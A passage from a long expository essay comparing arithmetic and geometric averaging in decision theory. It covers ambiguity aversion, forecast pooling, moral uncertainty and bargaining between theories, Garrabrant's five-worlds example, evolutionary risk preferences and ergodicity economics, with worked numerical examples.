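where each π is a probability distribution that might be the correct one, u is an ordinary utility function and φ is an increasing function. If φ is the logarithm and u is simply wealth, this is the logarithm of G across hypotheses of E within them. Their model then recommends staking 62.5% on the coin.

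Their motivation comes from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is blue or green. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because adding green to both bets shouldn't change which is better.

The nested rule can produce this pattern. Suppose a bettor has 10 dollars, the prize is another 100, and the two unknown balls are equally likely to be both blue or both green. Expected wealth is then as follows:

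| Bet | If both are blue | If both are green | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Blue | 76.7 | 10 | 27.7 |
| Blue or green | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Red or green | 43.3 | 110 | 69.0 |

In the working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) explain why someone might treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but consider that figure much less well informed than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and so may want to be more cautious about it. On this view, information about which hypothesis is true is "less hard" than information about chances.

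This gives a reason for some caution, but it doesn't single out the logarithm. In applied work, economists often use φ(t) = t^(1−α)/(1−α), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The logarithm is the limiting case at α = 1. For the coin, the recommended stake is 100% at α = 0, 62.5% at α = 1, and about 30% at α = 2. As α grows without limit, the bettor considers only the least favorable hypothesis and doesn't bet. Klibanoff and colleagues use φ to describe a person's taste. The logarithm had a special advantage in averaging across people because it made their different units irrelevant, but wealth is in dollars under both hypotheses about the coin.

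### Epstein's objection and the reply

In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) objected that the model puts the boundary in the wrong place. In his first thought experiment, a second urn determines what goes into Ellsberg's urn. The second urn has one ball labelled r and two others labelled b or g in unknown proportions. If someone draws r, Ellsberg's urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If they draw b, it gets one red and two blue, and if they draw g, one red and two green.

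People who dislike ambiguity should presumably also prefer betting on r to betting on b. But if the basic states are the colors of the final ball, the composition of Ellsberg's urn is the hypothesis, and the model treats bets on hypotheses as ordinary lotteries. The model therefore doesn't allow this pattern for the urn people know least about.

Epstein's second complaint is that the model would make people mishandle known odds. Suppose we tell someone the exact contents of the second urn, and these match the probabilities they already had. They now face a two-stage lottery in which every chance is known. If their hypotheses and φ stay the same, they will still prefer red to blue, even when each has an overall chance of one third. Similarly, a bettor who knew that a fair toss had chosen between the 0.9 coin and the 0.3 coin would still stake 62.5%, although the chance of heads is 0.6.

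In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), Klibanoff and colleagues replied that Epstein had chosen too small a set of states. They count the draws from both urns as states and the unknown contents of the second urn as the hypotheses. They use six balls, two of them labelled r. The chance of drawing r is 1/3 under every hypothesis, while the chance of drawing b ranges from 0 to 2/3, so someone who dislikes ambiguity prefers to bet on r. For bets on Ellsberg's urn, the chance of blue ranges only from 1/9 to 5/9, so ambiguity aversion is stronger for bets on the second urn, as Epstein thought it should be. Once someone learns the second urn's contents, only one hypothesis remains, and the model becomes ordinary expected utility.

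A bettor who knows that a fair toss selected the coin has a single hypothesis, with a chance of 0.6, and stakes 100%, because known chances go inside the cluster. A bettor who doesn't know how the coin was selected, and merely thinks that 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, has two hypotheses and stakes 62.5%, because uncertainty about the chances goes outside the cluster.

This is the clearest rule so far for placing the boundary, and it answers Epstein's complaint about known odds. But the boundary then depends largely on which states the modeller chooses. Epstein had anticipated this reply, objecting that if the second urn exists only in someone's mind, a modeller can always add states to explain away awkward choices. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that their model is testable where there are two physical urns, and that the states should cover whatever information the person has. Outside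 the laboratory, though, people rarely know any chances exactly, and someone who doubts that the selecting toss was fair has several hypotheses again.

*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth model another foundation. It also considers a special case, where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, which suggests a more practical test. Repeated tosses can show whether a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.3, so these would count as separate hypotheses. Uncertainty about how the next toss will land would stay inside each hypothesis, because earlier tosses can't settle it. The test also fits Garrabrant's interest in learning, but not his argument for Kelly betting, which gives heads and tails separate shares even when the bettor knows the coin's chances exactly.

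In another of Epstein's examples, two urns contain red and blue balls, and each urn's chance of red is 0.2 or 0.8, independently and with equal probability. If you bet on red from either urn, your chance of winning has a geometric average of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. If you toss a coin to decide which urn to bet on, your chance is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.8 under the four combined hypotheses, and the geometric average is about 0.45. Epstein thought it natural for people to see no benefit in the toss. Klibanoff and colleagues compared the toss to diversifying investments, and cited an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found some support for their view.

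### Averaging forecasts

People also use arithmetic or geometric averaging to combine forecasts. This is easy to confuse with the nested rule, but combining forecasts means averaging credences, or degrees of belief, whereas the nested rule averages what a bettor expects to have.

Suppose one forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, and we trust them equally. A linear pool takes the arithmetic average, 0.6. A logarithmic pool takes the rescaled geometric average that Lee and colleagues used to combine agents. That gives √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52 for heads and √(0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26 for tails, or about 0.66 and 0.34 after rescaling. How much to bet also depends on the bettor's goal. At even odds, a Kelly bettor would stake 20% with the linear pool and about 32.5% with the logarithmic one, while someone who maximizes expected wealth would stake everything with either.

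If 0.9 and 0.3 are the possible chances of heads for a single coin, the laws of probability require the linear average. The 62.5% bettor accepts that the overall probability of heads is 0.6 and departs from orthodox theory only in how they evaluate bets. With two forecasters, we can choose between the linear and logarithmic pools. If one forecaster gives heads a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, however confident the other forecaster is, but the linear pool isn't.

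The pools also respond differently to new evidence. If both forecasters learn something that doubles their odds of heads, the logarithmic pool's odds double too. Doubling the linear pool's odds would raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.75, but it rises only to about 0.70 unless we also change how much we trust each forecaster. We would use Bayes' rule to make that change if the forecasters were rival hypotheses.

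Using a geometric average for wealth can even produce an arithmetic average of beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a market for shares that pay 1 dollar if an event happens. At a price of m, a Kelly bettor with wealth w and credence p wants to buy

w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance when Σ w(p − m) = 0, so the market price is the average of the bettors' credences, weighted by their wealth. Each of them maximizes the geometric expectation of their own wealth, and together they form a linear pool.

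## Averaging across moral theories

A bettor can measure wealth in dollars whichever hypothesis about a coin is true, but someone unsure which moral theory is right has no such common measure. One theory may rank acts by the welfare they produce and another by whether they break a promise, and neither theory determines how much welfare is worth one broken promise.

### The weighted sum

The most popular rule for moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an act on a theory is a number for how strong the reasons to do it are if that theory is right. If a person has credence pᵢ in theory i, and uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of act a on that theory, the rule selects the act with the largest

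Σ pᵢ · uᵢ(a)

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended this rule in a 2020 book, and *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) still treats it as the standard one.

The main attraction of the sum is that it accounts for stakes. Lloyd gives an example in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* in which someone has credence 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Each theory's best act is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other, while a third act is worth 9 on both. A person who follows the likelier theory runs a 49% risk of doing something terrible. The sum favours the third act, which scores 9, over the likelier theory's best act, which scores only 0.2.

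The same sensitivity causes trouble when one theory's numbers are very large. Suppose a person has credence 0.9 in theory A and 0.1 in theory B. Act X is worth 10 on A and 1 on B, and act Y is worth 2 on A and 1,000 on B. The weighted sum is 9.1 for X and 101.8 for Y, so the person should do Y, although they are 90% sure that X is five times as good. Even if their credence in B were only 0.01, Y would score higher, at about 12 to 9.9. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with low credence determines the choice in this way.

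The meaning of the 1,000 is also unclear. Dividing all of B's values by 1,000 leaves every preference on B unchanged, but the sums become about 9.0 for X and 1.9 for Y, so X wins. Applying the rule requires deciding how a unit on A compares with a unit on B, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense.

One response is to rescale each theory, for example so that the worst available act scores 0 and the best scores 1. This is relative utilitarianism applied to theories instead of people. In the example, X then scores 0.9 and Y scores 0.1. Others rescale the theories to have equal variance.

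Another response keeps the original numbers but changes the average. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) considers trimming extreme evaluations before averaging, or taking the median weighted by credence. The median is 10 for X and 2 for Y, so theory B no longer affects the result. But with only two theories, the median is always the evaluation given by the theory with more than half the credence, so using it would mean choosing the terrible act in Lloyd's example. With more theories, finding the middle evaluation also requires a common scale.

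### Theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the sum with a Nash bargain. They model each theory as a party to a negotiation and use the person's credences as exponents:

Π (E[uᵢ] − dᵢ)^pᵢ

The expectation E covers uncertainty about an act's outcome, and dᵢ is the value, according to theory i, of the outcome without an agreement. The average is therefore arithmetic over empirical uncertainty within each theory and geometric over moral uncertainty across theories. Garrabrant nests the two averages in the same way, but with people instead of theories.

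With both fallbacks at 0, the two rules give these scores:

| Act | Sum | Product | Sum with B divided by 1,000 | Product with B divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Y | 101.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Rescaling B reverses the ranking by the sum. It halves both products, so X stays ahead by the same ratio.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the person randomize, and in that case theory B does get something. If the person does Y with probability q, the product is

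(10 − 8q)^0.9 × (1 + 999q)^0.1

This is largest at q ≈ 0.12, where it is about 11.7. The best policy is to do X most of the time and Y about one time in eight.

### Fallbacks for theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the negotiation between theories is only a metaphor and that no fact determines the disagreement point. They propose choosing whichever point makes the rule give satisfactory advice. Their candidates include the worst available result according to each theory, a lottery in which each theory determines the choice with probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

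The choice of fallback can matter a great deal. If the fallback is the worst available result, which is 2 on A and 1 on B, the product recommends doing Y with probability 0.1, which equals the credence in B. If the fallback on A were below −70, perhaps because doing nothing would be a disaster on that theory, the product would recommend Y for certain. The loss from disagreement on A would then be too large for A's credence of 0.9 to offset. A single theory can therefore still dictate what the bargaining rule recommends, though less easily than with the sum.

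Setting the fallback at the worst available result also lets useless options affect the choice, as it did for Ann and Ben. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The applications have these values:

| Application | All creatures | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
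| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two credences are equal. Without the rat experiment, the worst values are 10 and 0, and the product selects the disease program. Adding the experiment lowers the fallback on the all-creatures theory to −50, and the product then selects the cash, although nobody would fund the experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that, when setting the fallback, we ignore any option that another option beats on every theory. The rescaled sum has the same problem, and the same remedy works there.

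### Large decisions and small ones

A more stubborn difficulty is that the bargain depends on how a person divides up their decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a commonsense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favors killing the one but cares far more about extinction. The commonsense theory slightly favors helping the homeless but treats the killing as far more serious. The combined choices have these values, with the utilitarian theory first:

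| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes both decisions together, with the fallback at −10 on each theory, the product is highest when she lets the two die and funds the prevention of extinction, which has a value of 9 on both theories. If she takes them separately, the two equally credible theories conflict on each decision and no compromise is available, so she should toss a fair coin for each. The two tosses together have an expected value of 0 on both theories.

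The ordinary sum recommends the good compromise either way, as long as the theories' units stay fixed and the two issues are independent. This is only a partial advantage, because the sum's critics say it lacks fixed units. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each decision, the two options tie each time, so the sum doesn't recommend the compromise either.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) reply in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of two acts, so she should consider all four combinations. No one can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so no one has to bargain over one. This is a natural limit, but it makes the right act depend on how well a person can plan. Someone who could think about only one decision at a time would have to toss the coins.

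### Splitting a donation or tossing for it

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main complaint is about the order of the averages. Many people who are torn between two charities want to split their money. The product can support splitting even when each theory values every dollar equally. Suppose a donor has equal credence in two theories, and each theory counts only the money that goes to its own charity. If the whole fund is worth 1 and the fallbacks are 0, an even split is worth 0.5 on each theory, so its geometric average is 0.5. Giving everything to one charity is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, so its geometric average is 0.

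But tossing a coin to decide where the whole fund goes also has an expected value of 0.5 on each theory, so it ties with the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy to toss a coin. Lloyd is less sure that the tie is a mistake.

Averaging in the opposite order would break the tie, scoring the split at 0.5 and the toss at 0. But like the ex post rule for Ann and Ben, it sometimes rejects an option that every party prefers. A person who is unsure which theory is right would find this hard to justify, because the rejected option is better whichever theory is true.

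In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the sum, the one with rescaled theories. But in the paper published in 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Parliaments and marketplaces

The bargaining approach grew out of a looser idea, the moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and does what the delegates would decide. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that invited readers to work out the details, asked what would happen if delegates blackmailed each other.

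In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) have the delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without the negotiation, this would be Thompson sampling over moral theories. The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions, because a small party might otherwise win. Newberry and Ord then drop the lottery but have the delegates negotiate as if it will happen. The option with the most votes wins.

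Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favors pork pie, her favorite. She has 30% credence that vertebrates matter too, which favors linguine with clams, and 10% credence that all animals matter, which favors lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes. If she followed her likeliest theory, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They think the curry would probably have the highest sum too.

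They also argue that parliaments are better than the sum at finding compromises. Suppose one act is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.4 on both. Under a sum, at least one of the extremes scores higher than the compromise, whatever the weights. Under the product, the compromise scores highest if the credences are equal and lotteries are not allowed. If lotteries are allowed, a coin toss between the extremes beats the compromise, because it is worth 0.5 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that a compromise worth 0.7 on both theories scores higher under the product than every lottery, as long as each theory has a credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

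Another approach divides a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposed giving these shares to representatives of the theories and letting them bargain. Lloyd developed a similar theory in terms of property rights, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the moral marketplace.

They consider a donor, Jane, who is torn between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens at home. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 40% credence in one on which soup kitchens have the same advantage. Count the good a dollar does at the less effective cause as one unit under each theory, and suppose she has $100 to give. If she gives d dollars to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the credence-weighted sum of the good she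 does is 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so she should give everything to deworming. In the marketplace, the theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. A theory with 1% of her credence would control 1% of her money there, however high its stakes were.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule also gives 60% and 40% here if the fallback is the worst available result and each theory values every dollar equally. If the value of deworming grows with the square root of d, deworming gets only about 43%, because a Nash bargain gives less to a party whose marginal gains fall faster.

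The marketplace departs from proportional shares if every theory would gain by it. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The values on the two theories are

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

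Spending half on fertility and half on contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the even split as the disagreement point, and the Nash solution is then to buy nets.

This gives the fallback a clear meaning, but only for divisible resources. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they shouldn't, they can't divide the act in proportion to those credences. In one version of the marketplace, they push him with probability 0.1. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". A second version selects the act most likely to win the lottery, much as Newberry and Ord do. That avoids the random killing, but when no deal is available, the choice depends entirely on a theory with 51% of the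 credence.

### How to count theories

Following one's most likely moral theory requires a way to decide what counts as a single theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten variants. Egoism is then the most likely single theory, since each variant of utilitarianism has only 9%. Under this rule, the person should follow egoism even if all ten variants condemn what it recommends.

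The product with credences as exponents avoids the simplest form of this problem. If someone lists theory B twice, with credence 0.05 each time, its contribution is

u^0.05 × u^0.05 = u^0.1

which is what it was before.

The marketplace is more sensitive to listing a theory twice, because Kaczmarek and colleagues give every representative the same exponent and let credence affect only the fallback. Suppose two theories with equal credence can divide 6 units of gain from a trade. Maximizing the product of their gains gives each theory 3. If someone lists the first theory twice, with half its credence each time, the product becomes g² × (6 − g), where g is that theory's gain, and the theory gets 4. Using credences as exponents would restore the even division.

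When variants of a theory disagree, weighting by credence doesn't stop the ranking of acts from depending on how we divide up the theories. The division determines which uncertainties we average arithmetically, within a theory, and which geometrically, across theories. Suppose utilitarianism has credence 0.6, split equally between two variants, and a rival theory has 0.4. One act is worth 4 on the rival theory, 1 on the first variant and 9 on the second. Another act is worth 4 on all three. If we treat utilitarianism as one theory, the first act is worth 5 on it and about 4.6 overall, so it ranks above the second act. If we treat the variants as separate theories, their geometric average for the first act is 3 and its overall value is about 3.4, so it ranks below the second act.

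A reasonable policy is to put variants in the same cluster if they share a unit. The grant-maker's two utilitarianisms share one, since both could give a human life the same value and differ only over whether animals also count. Utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying have no common unit. Adding requires a common unit, so the policy uses arithmetic averages only for theories that share one.

But that policy still permits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but who spends nearly all her money on helping them because there are so many. Suppose her credence that they can suffer is one in a million, and that her money could help a billion times as many insects as people. If this is a question of fact within a single utilitarian theory, helping insects has a thousand times the expected value of helping people, and that theory's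 representative will bargain for insects. If "insects matter" is a separate theory with an exponent of one in a million, even a billionfold increase in its gain raises the product by only about 0.002%. Whether insects can suffer seems to be a question of fact, so the bargaining rule doesn't prevent fanaticism in the very case that makes the rule attractive.

### Disagreement or ignorance

Advocates of the sum argue that because expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, expected choiceworthiness should be the default for uncertainty about morality. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, whereas moral theories may have no common scale. They would also rather look for a good compromise between theories than a good gamble on them. MacAskill himself had compared moral uncertainty to a society whose members disagree.

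The appeal of compromise may be misleading. Lloyd cites evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse put four fifths into stocks. Splitting a donation between moral theories could come from the same habit of spreading money across whatever options are presented. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but this is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't share his intuition about donations.

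The reasons for multiplying in other cases are also weaker for moral theories. Like an empirical hypothesis, a moral theory can't refuse a deal, and ignoring it wrongs nobody. The argument from exploration doesn't apply either, because acting on a moral theory rarely produces evidence for or against it. The remaining reason is that moral theories lack a common unit, but the rescaled sum also handles that, though less neatly.

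Some writers use credences to represent real disagreement. Szabo and Modgil, who study which values an AI system should act on, mostly treat a theory's credence as the share of people who endorse it. They then adjust the credences for each act, for example by giving less weight to a prediction of consequences that a machine had no time to check. In one case, a rescue robot can enter the left or the right room of a burning hospital. The left room is worth 1 on the first theory and 4 on the second, and the right room is worth 0 and 3, so both theories favor the left room. But the adjusted weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted sum is 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot enters the right room.

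Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the total, and they don't think it is necessarily a defect. The result is harder to accept if the weights represent people, since everyone would have preferred the other room. Multiplying wouldn't prevent it either. If we add 1 to every value to avoid a zero, the weighted products are about 2.9 for the left room and 3.3 for the right.

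If the weights do stand for people, the original reason for a Nash bargain applies, because those people can object to an arrangement that ignores them. But the bargain should then be over what they would gain or lose, and two people who endorse the same theory may have quite different interests. For one person who is unsure what is right, the sum is the better rule wherever the theories share a unit. Where they don't, the product is a reasonable substitute, provided the person can defend a fallback.

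## Averaging across possible worlds and repeated chances

One person's values in different possible worlds normally share a unit, so the main reason for multiplying across people and moral theories doesn't apply to worlds. Garrabrant gives a different reason in *Respecting your Local Preferences*. He thinks some of a person's preferences concern only the world the person is in, and that these call for a geometric average across worlds.

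### Five worlds and two buttons

Garrabrant's agent is in one of five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and divides its time between two buttons. One button lets it play video games. Each press of the other has a small chance of saving the world, and this chance is i times as large in world i as in world 1. The agent has a working part with weight 2/3 and a playing part with weight 1/3. The two parts use Nash bargaining to set pᵢ, the share of its time that the agent spends on the world-saving button in world i, and each part gets a utility of 0 if they don't agree.

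Suppose that both parts average arithmetically across worlds. Apart from constant factors, their values are then

W = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

F = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

and the bargain maximizes W^(2/3) × F^(1/3), or equivalently W² × F. Working slightly more in world i changes the logarithm of W² × F at the rate 2i/W − 1/F, which is positive if i is greater than W/(2F). If the agent works full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and never in worlds 1 and 2, then W = 12, F = 2 and W/(2F) = 3. More work would lower the score in worlds 1 and 2, less work would lower it in worlds 4 and 5, and world 3 is exactly at the threshold. This is therefore the best deal, as Garrabrant also finds.

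If the parts instead bargain separately in each world, they maximize (i × p)^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3) in world i. The factor i^(2/3) doesn't depend on p, so the agent works 2/3 of the time in every world. W is then 10 and F is 5/3, both lower than in the joint deal. Jenny's moral theories likewise did worse when she took her decisions one at a time.

Garrabrant prefers to divide the playing part into five, one for each world, with weight 1/15 each. This amounts to a geometric average of playing time across worlds. The score is W^(10/15) times the product of all five (1 − pᵢ)^(1/15). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

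10i/W = 1/(1 − pᵢ), so 1 − pᵢ = W/(10i)

Since W = 15 − Σ i(1 − pᵢ), substituting gives W = 15 − W/2, so W = 10 and 1 − pᵢ = 1/i. The agent works 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in worlds 1 to 5. Garrabrant reaches the same shares without calculus by rescaling the factors so that the score is the geometric mean of fifteen numbers that always add up to 150. The score therefore can't exceed 10, and it equals 10 with these shares.

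The working part could also average geometrically, which gives four combinations:

| Working part | Playing part | Share of time working in worlds 1 to 5 | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| E | G | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |
| G | E | 2/3 in each | 10 | 1.67 |
| G | G | 2/3 in each | 10 | 1.67 |

If both parts use G, the score splits into one factor per world, so the result is the same as bargaining separately.

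Compared with separate bargains, Garrabrant's preferred deal yields as much work and more play in total, but the agent plays only 1/4 of the time in world 4 and 1/5 in world 5, instead of 1/3. He calls this the most updateless version of the bargain, because the parts trade across worlds as much as possible. He accepts that an agent might play more than this, since the parts in other worlds aren't there to enforce their claims on this one, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. This reasoning holds in worlds 4 and 5, where ending the trade would mean more play, but in worlds 1 and 2 it would mean less, because the agent would work 2/3 of the time instead of never or half the time.

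### Which preferences are local

Garrabrant treats the two parts differently because he thinks only the playing part has local preferences. The working part cares as much about saving another world as about saving this one, so it is willing to give up time in world 1 for more time in world 5. The playing part wants to play in the world it is in. Garrabrant regards the playing part, before it knows which world that is, as a coalition of versions that won't trade unlimited amounts of one version's play for another's. He thinks it would rather have play distributed equally than have a larger total concentrated in a few futures. In his view, an agent that never plays in some world would be exploiting the playing part there.

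This suggests averaging a preference arithmetically over all the worlds it concerns and geometrically over worlds to which it applies separately. But an agent may want to spread play across worlds for a more ordinary reason. Suppose long sessions become boring, so that playing for a share t of the time is worth √t. With arithmetic averages for both parts, the agent works about 0, 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94 of the time in worlds 1 to 5. Orthodox theory can therefore explain why the agent plays at least a little in every world.

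To separate the two explanations, imagine a single session of play that can't be divided, so that boredom is irrelevant. One plan gives the agent the session for certain in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Another gives it a 40% chance of the session in every world. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has a 40% chance of playing under either plan. The arithmetic average is 0.4 for both plans, but taking the expectation within each world and then the geometric average across worlds gives 0 for the first plan and 0.4 for the second. Self-interest can't easily explain a preference for the second plan, because the agent's chances are the same. The preference makes sense only if the agent thinks of its counterparts in worlds 3, 4 and 5 as others who deserve a chance.

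The zero point matters here too. Suppose the playing part also gets enjoyment worth as much as playing for a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. Adding this 0.25 to each version's value changes the best working shares to 0, 0.63, 0.83, 0.94 and 1. The agent never presses the play button in world 5, even though each version still has a separate factor in the product, and Garrabrant would count this as exploitation.

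### Private and shared luck

Biologists and economists have studied a case in which the right average depends on whether risks are correlated, and we can choose it without asking what a preference is about. Suppose each member of a large lineage is equally likely to have good luck, averaging 1.5 offspring, or bad luck, averaging 0.6. If each member's luck is independent, about half do well in each generation, and the lineage grows by the arithmetic average, a factor of 1.05 per generation. If they all share the same luck, as with the weather, the whole lineage grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% each generation. One good and one bad generation together multiply its size by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it typically shrinks by about 5% per generation.

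A type that treats private and shared risks alike will therefore lose out to one that is more careful with shared risks. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that natural selection in a random environment favors a type that is strictly less averse to private risk than to shared risk. He also found that such a type may choose a gamble that is dominated in the usual sense. For example, if each member tosses its own coin for 1.5 or 0.6 offspring, the lineage's growth factor is 1.05. A shared coin for 1.6 or 0.65 is better for each member whichever way it lands, but the lineage's growth factor is only √(1.6 × 0.65), or about 1.02.

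The general formula has the same structure as Garrabrant's nesting. For each shared state s, let pₛ be its probability and mₛ the average number of offspring in that state. Private luck averages out within each state, and the population multiplies by mₛ. Over many generations, each state occurs about as often as its probability implies, so the growth factor per generation is

Π mₛ^pₛ

The average is arithmetic over private luck and geometric over shared luck, and each shared state is a cluster.

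A lineage can also do better by making its members behave differently. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives an example in which each member can have 1 offspring for certain or take a shared gamble with equal chances of 4 or 0.25. The growth factor is 1 if everyone plays safe or everyone gambles. If half do each, the population multiplies by 2.5 or 0.625, and the growth factor is 1.25. The paper shows that splitting the population is best whenever the safe number lies between the harmonic and arithmetic means of the gamble, here about 0.47 and 2.13. It also finds that growth is nearly the best possible when members' aversion to shared risk is spread evenly from zero to twice that of a logarithmic utility. Identical members could do just as well in the example if each tossed a private coin to decide whether to gamble.

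This gives a factual rule for drawing the boundary, but it doesn't support Garrabrant's rule for people, because it takes the averages in the opposite order. In a lineage, the arithmetic average over members comes first, so it makes no difference which of them have offspring. Giving everything to Ann and nothing to Ben is fine if it produces more descendants. If we count the size of the whole lineage as the outcome, the rule is ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Robson's departures from orthodox theory appear only when we look at one member's gamble alone, because we can't tell from that member's own chances whether the others share the risk.

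The timing of reproduction also matters. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* uses a continuous-time model that distinguishes environmental variations, which affect birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which reduce a population all at once. Suppose everyone shares good spells, in which the population grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and bad spells, in which it shrinks at 20%. If the two take up equal time, the population grows at an average continuous rate of 5% a year. This is the arithmetic average of the growth rates, even though the luck is shared. The corresponding growth factor is the geometric average of the growth factors in good and bad spells, so we can't choose between E and G until we know which quantity to average.

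Everyone shares the same luck about which possible world is actual, but shared luck requires a geometric average only if its effects multiply from one generation to the next. After a single generation, a lineage has an expected 1.05 members for each one it started with, whether or not its members share their luck. The effects don't multiply across the five worlds in Garrabrant's example either, because his agent is in only one of them.

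### Growth over time

Gambles can compound over a person's life if each changes the money available for the next. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, considers a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but someone who keeps betting all their wealth typically loses about 5% a round. After 20 rounds, the average result is about 2.65 times the starting wealth, but the median is about 0.35 times, and only about a quarter of players are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, about one in 7,000 players is ahead.

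Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, calls his approach ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value at a single time. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, and Peters thinks economists were wrong to use its expected value as a guide to what happens to one person. He argues that an expected value averages over copies of the player in parallel universes, whose winnings the player can't share: "I do not live spread out across a multiverse". An earlier paper, *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009), also described the average across copies as an average over all possible universes.

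If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, they typically lose only about 0.2% a round. Three players typically gain about 1.6%, and the figure approaches 5% as the group grows. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) explains that without pooling, the growth rate of average wealth depends on the order in which one takes two limits. If we first let the number of copies of a player grow without limit, their average wealth grows by 5% a round. If we first let the number of rounds grow without limit, even the average over a million copies eventually shrinks by about 5% a round, because the very lucky sequences that keep the expected value high become too rare to occur in any of the copies.

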